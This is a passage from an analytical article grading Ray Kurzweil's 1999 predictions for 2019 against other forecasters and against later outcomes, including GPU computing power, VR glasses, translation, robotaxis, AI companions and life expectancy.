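Splitting a sentence into separate predictions has a similar effect. If a grader counts neural networks and genetic algorithms separately, Kurzweil gets one success out of two even under the strict rule. Scores are therefore hard to compare when graders divide the predictions differently, even if they agree on every fact.

### Would other forecasters have done worse?

Armstrong thought that "most people's 1999 predictions about 2019 would have been a lot worse", a remark Slashdot repeated. Testing this directly would require a collection of ordinary people's forecasts from 1999. Someone who had rejected all 105 of Kurzweil's statements would have agreed with about two thirds of the volunteers' ratings. This is a narrow comparison, because that person would have made no forecasts of their own, and rejecting bold claims is much easier than describing a future.

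Published forecasts from other people offer a better comparison. In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Muehlhauser (2016) recounts in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate these forecasts from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45% had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate.

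Under a nearly identical cutoff, eight of Kurzweil's 105 predictions for 2019 (8%) had a mean score below 2. The cutoff was, if anything, easier for him to meet, because a prediction that had plainly come true earned a 1 on Armstrong's scale but earned a 2 on Albright's unless the expert also found it remarkable. Kahn and Wiener were also predicting up to 33 years ahead, compared with Kurzweil's 20.

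But the two lists contain different kinds of predictions. Many of Kahn and Wiener's require only that a technology exist or find some use, such as "multiple applications for lasers". Kurzweil often predicts that most people will use a technology routinely, which is more likely to prove wrong. Kahn and Wiener also made bold predictions, though, including human hibernation and excavation with nuclear explosives. Muehlhauser warns that it is hard to say how good 45% is without knowing what informed experts of 1967 would have predicted. He is more certain that Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident, because they wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the forecasts.

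The three science fiction writers whom Arb Research graded also did better than Kurzweil's 2019 set, scoring 32 to 47%. Those scores leave out near misses, which Luu would count as failures. He estimates that this would lower the three scores substantially but still leave them well above those of the futurists he graded. He also objects that some of the successes were too vague to grade, including a passage by Asimov that consists of questions about how computers might affect sport.

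Luu's own essay is useful for comparison because he graded several people by similar standards. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, so Kurzweil's 7% was ordinary for the profession. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50%, but Luu had picked him from memory as someone with a good record, while the other three came from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Armstrong may still be right about most people, but compared with other published forecasts, Kurzweil's 2019 predictions did no better than those of his fellow futurists and worse than those of Kahn and Wiener or the novelists.

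## Results by technology, in 2019 and since

Most of the graders relied on general knowledge and considered only what had happened by 2019. Measured outcomes provide a firmer check, and developments since 2019 help distinguish early predictions from wrong ones.

### Computing power

Kurzweil's prediction about computing power is the only one he extrapolated directly from data. He expected $4,000 in 1999 money to buy 20 quadrillion calculations per second in 2019. That sum was equivalent to about $6,100 in 2019. It would have bought five RTX 2080 Tis, NVIDIA's leading GeForce graphics card, at about $1,200 each, with almost nothing left for the rest of the computer.

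The University of Tübingen's *Rtx 2080 ti*, a specification page, lists 4,352 cores running at up to 1.635 billion cycles per second. Each core can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, so the peak speed of one card is:

4,352 cores × 2 operations × 1.635 billion cycles per second = 14.2 trillion operations per second

Five cards reach 71 trillion calculations per second, about 1/280 of the predicted speed. That figure is for 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about seven decimal digits. Neural networks can often use less precise numbers, which the card processes much faster on separate circuits.

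In 1999, $4,000 bought roughly as much as $8,000 did in 2026. The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs* lists a January 2025 launch price of $1,999 for NVIDIA's RTX 5090 card, so $8,000 would buy four at that price. The 2026 speeds below come from HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs*.

| Precision | 2019: five RTX 2080 Ti (trillion per second) | Shortfall | 2026: four RTX 5090 (trillion per second) | Shortfall |
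|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 71 | 280 times | 419 | 48 times |
| 16-bit | 569 | 35 times | 1,676 | 12 times |
| 8-bit | 1,139 | 18 times | 3,352 | 6 times |
| 4-bit | 2,277 | 9 times | 6,720 | 3 times |

The prediction failed in 2019 and still has not come true. NVIDIA advertises the newer card at twice the 4-bit speed shown here, but only for calculations in which the chip can skip half the numbers. Even at that speed, four cards reach only two thirds of the target. Many buyers also paid well above the launch price, and at $4,000 a card every 2026 shortfall would double.

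Kurzweil started from the speed of neural-network chips, so the lower rows are probably closer to what he meant. But if he counted a multiplication and an addition together as one calculation, all the shortfalls double. Luu, who thinks raw operation counts mean little, says such a figure isn't even a bad benchmark unless the kind of calculation is defined. The table supports him, since the shortfall on the same five cards ranges from 9 to 280 times.

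At 32 bits, the budget bought about six times as much computation in 2026 as in 2019, a doubling every 2.7 years. Kurzweil had assumed a doubling every year, which would have multiplied the amount by 128. At 8 bits, the gain was only threefold. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* attributes much of the RTX 5090's advertised improvement to its support for 4-bit numbers. On a like-for-like comparison, the card was only 27% faster than the previous model.

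### Virtual reality and smart glasses

Kurzweil's prediction that people would routinely use displays in their glasses or contact lenses has not come true. Even among users of Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, only about 1% had a virtual reality headset in 2019, and the share was still below about 2% in 2025. Smart glasses have sold better. EssilorLuxottica, which makes them with Meta, reported selling more than 7 million pairs in 2025, but most had cameras and speakers and no display.

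Use of head-mounted displays by a few specialists doesn't fulfil the prediction because, as Luu points out, pilots already used them in 1999. Kurzweil also expected a single pair of glasses to overlay information, hold virtual objects in place and block out the room, but Luu found in 2022 that people still needed different devices for these jobs.

In 2017, a reader of *Reality vs. Kurzweil’s expectations* argued that such glasses depended on cheap processing power, so Kurzweil might miss 2019 but was unlikely to miss 2022, when computing would be three or four times cheaper. Computing got cheaper, but the glasses did not become routine. Comfort was probably a bigger obstacle than processing power, as Kling thought. The fully convincing touch booths are not in general use either.

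### Computers in everything

Computers have spread much as Kurzweil expected, but they haven't disappeared from view. According to the Pew Research Center, 81% of American adults owned a smartphone in 2019 and 91% in 2025. The research firm IoT Analytics estimated that there were about 10 billion other connected devices, such as meters, speakers and watches, in 2019 and 21 billion in 2025.

The prediction that computers would disappear into walls, chairs and jewelry has come true in part. Most people still do their computing on devices with visible screens. IEEE Spectrum wrote of a similar Kurzweil forecast that, on the loosest reading, "disappearing" computers only means that devices get smarter, smaller and more popular, which took little insight to predict.

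### Speech and translation

Live translation arrived about six years late. At the end of 2019, Google offered a spoken interpreter on phones in 44 languages. It worked for simple exchanges but was not the high-quality translation that Kurzweil had described as routine. In 2022, Luu still called such translations "comically bad", though good enough to help a tourist get around. By 2025, Google offered live spoken translation in more than 70 languages, and both Google and Apple had added the feature to headphones. It is less clear whether people routinely use it in ordinary conversation.

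Kurzweil's prediction that deaf people would be able to read live captions of speech came true by 2019, though the captions appeared on phones rather than the glasses he had in mind. His prediction that keyboards would be rare has not come true.

### Self-driving cars

In late 2019, about 1,500 people a month were using Waymo's robotaxis in the suburbs of Phoenix, usually with a safety driver on board. The roboticist Rodney Brooks publishes a yearly check of his own cautious forecasts about self-driving cars, artificial intelligence and space. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (2020), he reported that none of them had yet proved too pessimistic.

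By November 2026, Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. The company found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Reliable automated driving has therefore arrived in some cities, several years later than Kurzweil predicted.

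The other parts of this prediction have not come true. Driverless rides are a tiny fraction of all car journeys, and the cars rely on their own sensors instead of systems built into the roads. Kurzweil also said that humans would no longer be allowed to drive themselves on highways. On November 11, 2026, California instead barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. In 2017, after a truck backed into a self-driving vehicle in Las Vegas, a reader of Kling's essay had already pointed out that the software drove well almost all the time but that people were still much better in unusual situations.

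### Tutors, companions and lifespan

Kurzweil predicted that simulated teachers would do most of the teaching in 2019. They did very little of it that year, unless YouTube videos count, as Kling tentatively suggested. By late 2025, about half of American teenagers had used a chatbot for schoolwork, according to Pew, but human teachers still ran the classes. The technology is late, and the prediction remains unmet.

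Kurzweil did better on companions. His prediction was met on time because he said only that people would be "beginning to" have relationships with automated personalities. Microsoft's Chinese chatbot Xiaoice, designed for emotional conversation, had reached 660 million users by 2019. In a 2025 survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, 72% of American teenagers said they had tried an AI companion.

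Kurzweil predicted a life expectancy of over one hundred years. In the United States, it was 78.8 years in 2019 and 79.0 in 2024, and the trend gives no indication that it will reach his figure.

### Software against hardware

In 2020, a LessWrong commenter who had graded some of Kurzweil's earlier predictions suggested that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. The commenter contrasted carbon nanotube chips, which were nowhere near replacing silicon, with speech recognition, live captions and translation, which had recently become usable. Someone in 1999 could not have predicted these successes just by extrapolating from the progress of the translation and speech programs of the time.

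Later events mostly support this. Luu judged that Kurzweil's "virtual artists" were "not even close in spirit in 2019", but programs that produce pictures and music on request have since become common. Nanotube computers, convincing artificial touch and hundred-year lifespans are still not common. This pattern is odd because Kurzweil measured hardware but relied on argument for software. His argument that simple learning methods would achieve a lot with enough computation has been a better guide than much of his hardware forecasting.

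The contrast is weaker for predictions about how widely people would use a technology. Simulated teachers and sales assistants are software, but most lessons and purchases still happen without them. Cochlear implants, which are both hardware and medicine, spread steadily.

Another commenter looked for patterns in the volunteers' ratings with principal component analysis, a method that finds the combinations of scores that account for most of the variation. The four largest components explained only 14%, 11%, 9% and 8% of the variation. The commenter concluded that no simple grouping explained the results, but was not sure they had used the software correctly.

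This is weak evidence against the software pattern. Armstrong's figures imply that roughly half of the variation in the ratings was between predictions, because the raters broadly agreed on which ones had failed. An analysis of why some predictions did better than others should therefore have found one component of about that size. The 14% figure suggests that the calculation removed each prediction's average score and mainly described how the raters differed. A better test would sort the 105 statements into software, hardware and biology and compare their mean scores.

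### Early, slow or wrong

If Kurzweil's dates were ten years early, his predictions for 2019 should be mostly true in 2029. If change happens at half the speed he expected, they should take forty years instead of twenty, which moves the date to 2039. One LessWrong commenter gave these explanations probabilities of 15% and 25%, leaving 60% for everything else. Armstrong expected a mixture of correct, premature and wrong predictions rather than a consistent delay.

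The first two explanations, a ten-year delay and progress at half speed, are hard to tell apart because both imply that 2019 should have looked like Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. By late 2026 they differ by only about three years, since a ten-year delay puts the world at 2016 on his timeline and half speed puts it at about 2013.

Of the technologies Kurzweil predicted for 2019, AI companions arrived on time and live translation about six years late. If 32-bit computing power keeps doubling every 2.7 years, it will reach his target in the early 2040s. Headset ownership among PC gamers has barely changed. Luu estimates that American life expectancy grows by about 0.2 years per year, and at that rate it would take more than a century to reach 100.

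Armstrong's view looks the most likely, although this section covers only selected technologies and does not regrade all 105 statements. Kurzweil's score will probably still rise. Most of his predictions stay true once they come true, so the total can improve even if the delays have nothing in common.

Another of Kling's readers thought Kurzweil's dates were about right for laboratory prototypes, but that he overlooked how long it takes to turn a prototype into a useful product. Microsoft and Apple, for example, both sold tablet computers years before the iPad made them popular. The reader's explanation fits self-driving cars fairly well, since working prototypes existed long before 2019, but it doesn't fit life expectancy or nanotube computers.

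### Curves without causes

Luu's explanation is that Kurzweil looked at the shape of a growth curve, not at what produced it. In the late 1990s, chipmakers were racing to beat the industry's official forecast, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. This briefly made progress look faster than exponential. As Luu remembers it, engineers widely expected the burst to end, and undergraduate courses discussed why.

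One reason was the approaching end of Dennard scaling. As transistors shrank, each used proportionally less power, so manufacturers could run chips faster without overheating them. Once that stopped, smaller transistors no longer brought the same gains in speed. Another reason was that signals were increasingly delayed by the wires between transistors, which did not speed up as the transistors did. Luu argues that a careful forecaster in 2000 would have given a range of outcomes, with a lot of weight on much slower growth.

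Kurzweil did expect Moore's law to end by 2020, but he wrongly assumed that a successor would take over without a pause. Silicon is still the standard material. Luu also accuses him of exaggerating the acceleration by fitting a curve to silicon chips plus a single much older point. That criticism doesn't apply to the 1999 graph, which included many older machines and which Kurzweil extended at a constant doubling time. The broader criticism still holds, because the graph could not show whether a successor to silicon chips was ready.

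Kurzweil's predictions about life expectancy are easier to judge. In 2001, he wrote that humans were adding "almost a half a year every year" to life expectancy and would add more than a year every year within a decade. Luu puts the rate at 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and attributes much of the worldwide gain to poorer countries catching up. American life expectancy was about 77 in 1999, so even a steady gain of 0.2 years a year would have raised it only to 81 by 2019.

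### Possible and wanted

A person can forecast a technology's cost correctly and still be wrong about how people will use it. Luu gives the example of Patrick Dixon, who was roughly right that phone lines would get cheaper but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them. Kurzweil made a similar leap in 2005, when he expected online shops to become virtual-reality environments where customers could interact with products and people. Luu objects that a company can also use better technology to provide the same service more cheaply, or a worse service more cheaply still.

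Kling's readers noted that people speak at 110 to 150 words a minute, while an amateur types about 40. But correcting dictation errors uses up much of the time saved. Typing is also more private in a crowded room, and some people prefer to write.

Remote meetings are the clearest example of a technology that was possible well before it was widely adopted. A LessWrong commenter pointed out in 2020 that most meetings and classes could have been online for about a decade, but people had not wanted them to be. The economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis estimate that Americans worked from home on about 7% of paid workdays in 2019 and about 60% in the spring of 2020. The pandemic made it harder and riskier to meet in person, and video software did not improve nearly enough in those few months to explain the increase.

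Remote work then declined, but it still made up about a quarter of workdays by 2025. The earlier resistance was therefore partly habit, which a long enough disruption could change, and partly a lasting preference for meeting in person. Most schools went back to teaching in person once they could, so the remote lessons of 2020 did not make Kurzweil merely a year early, a possibility that readers of *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* debated.
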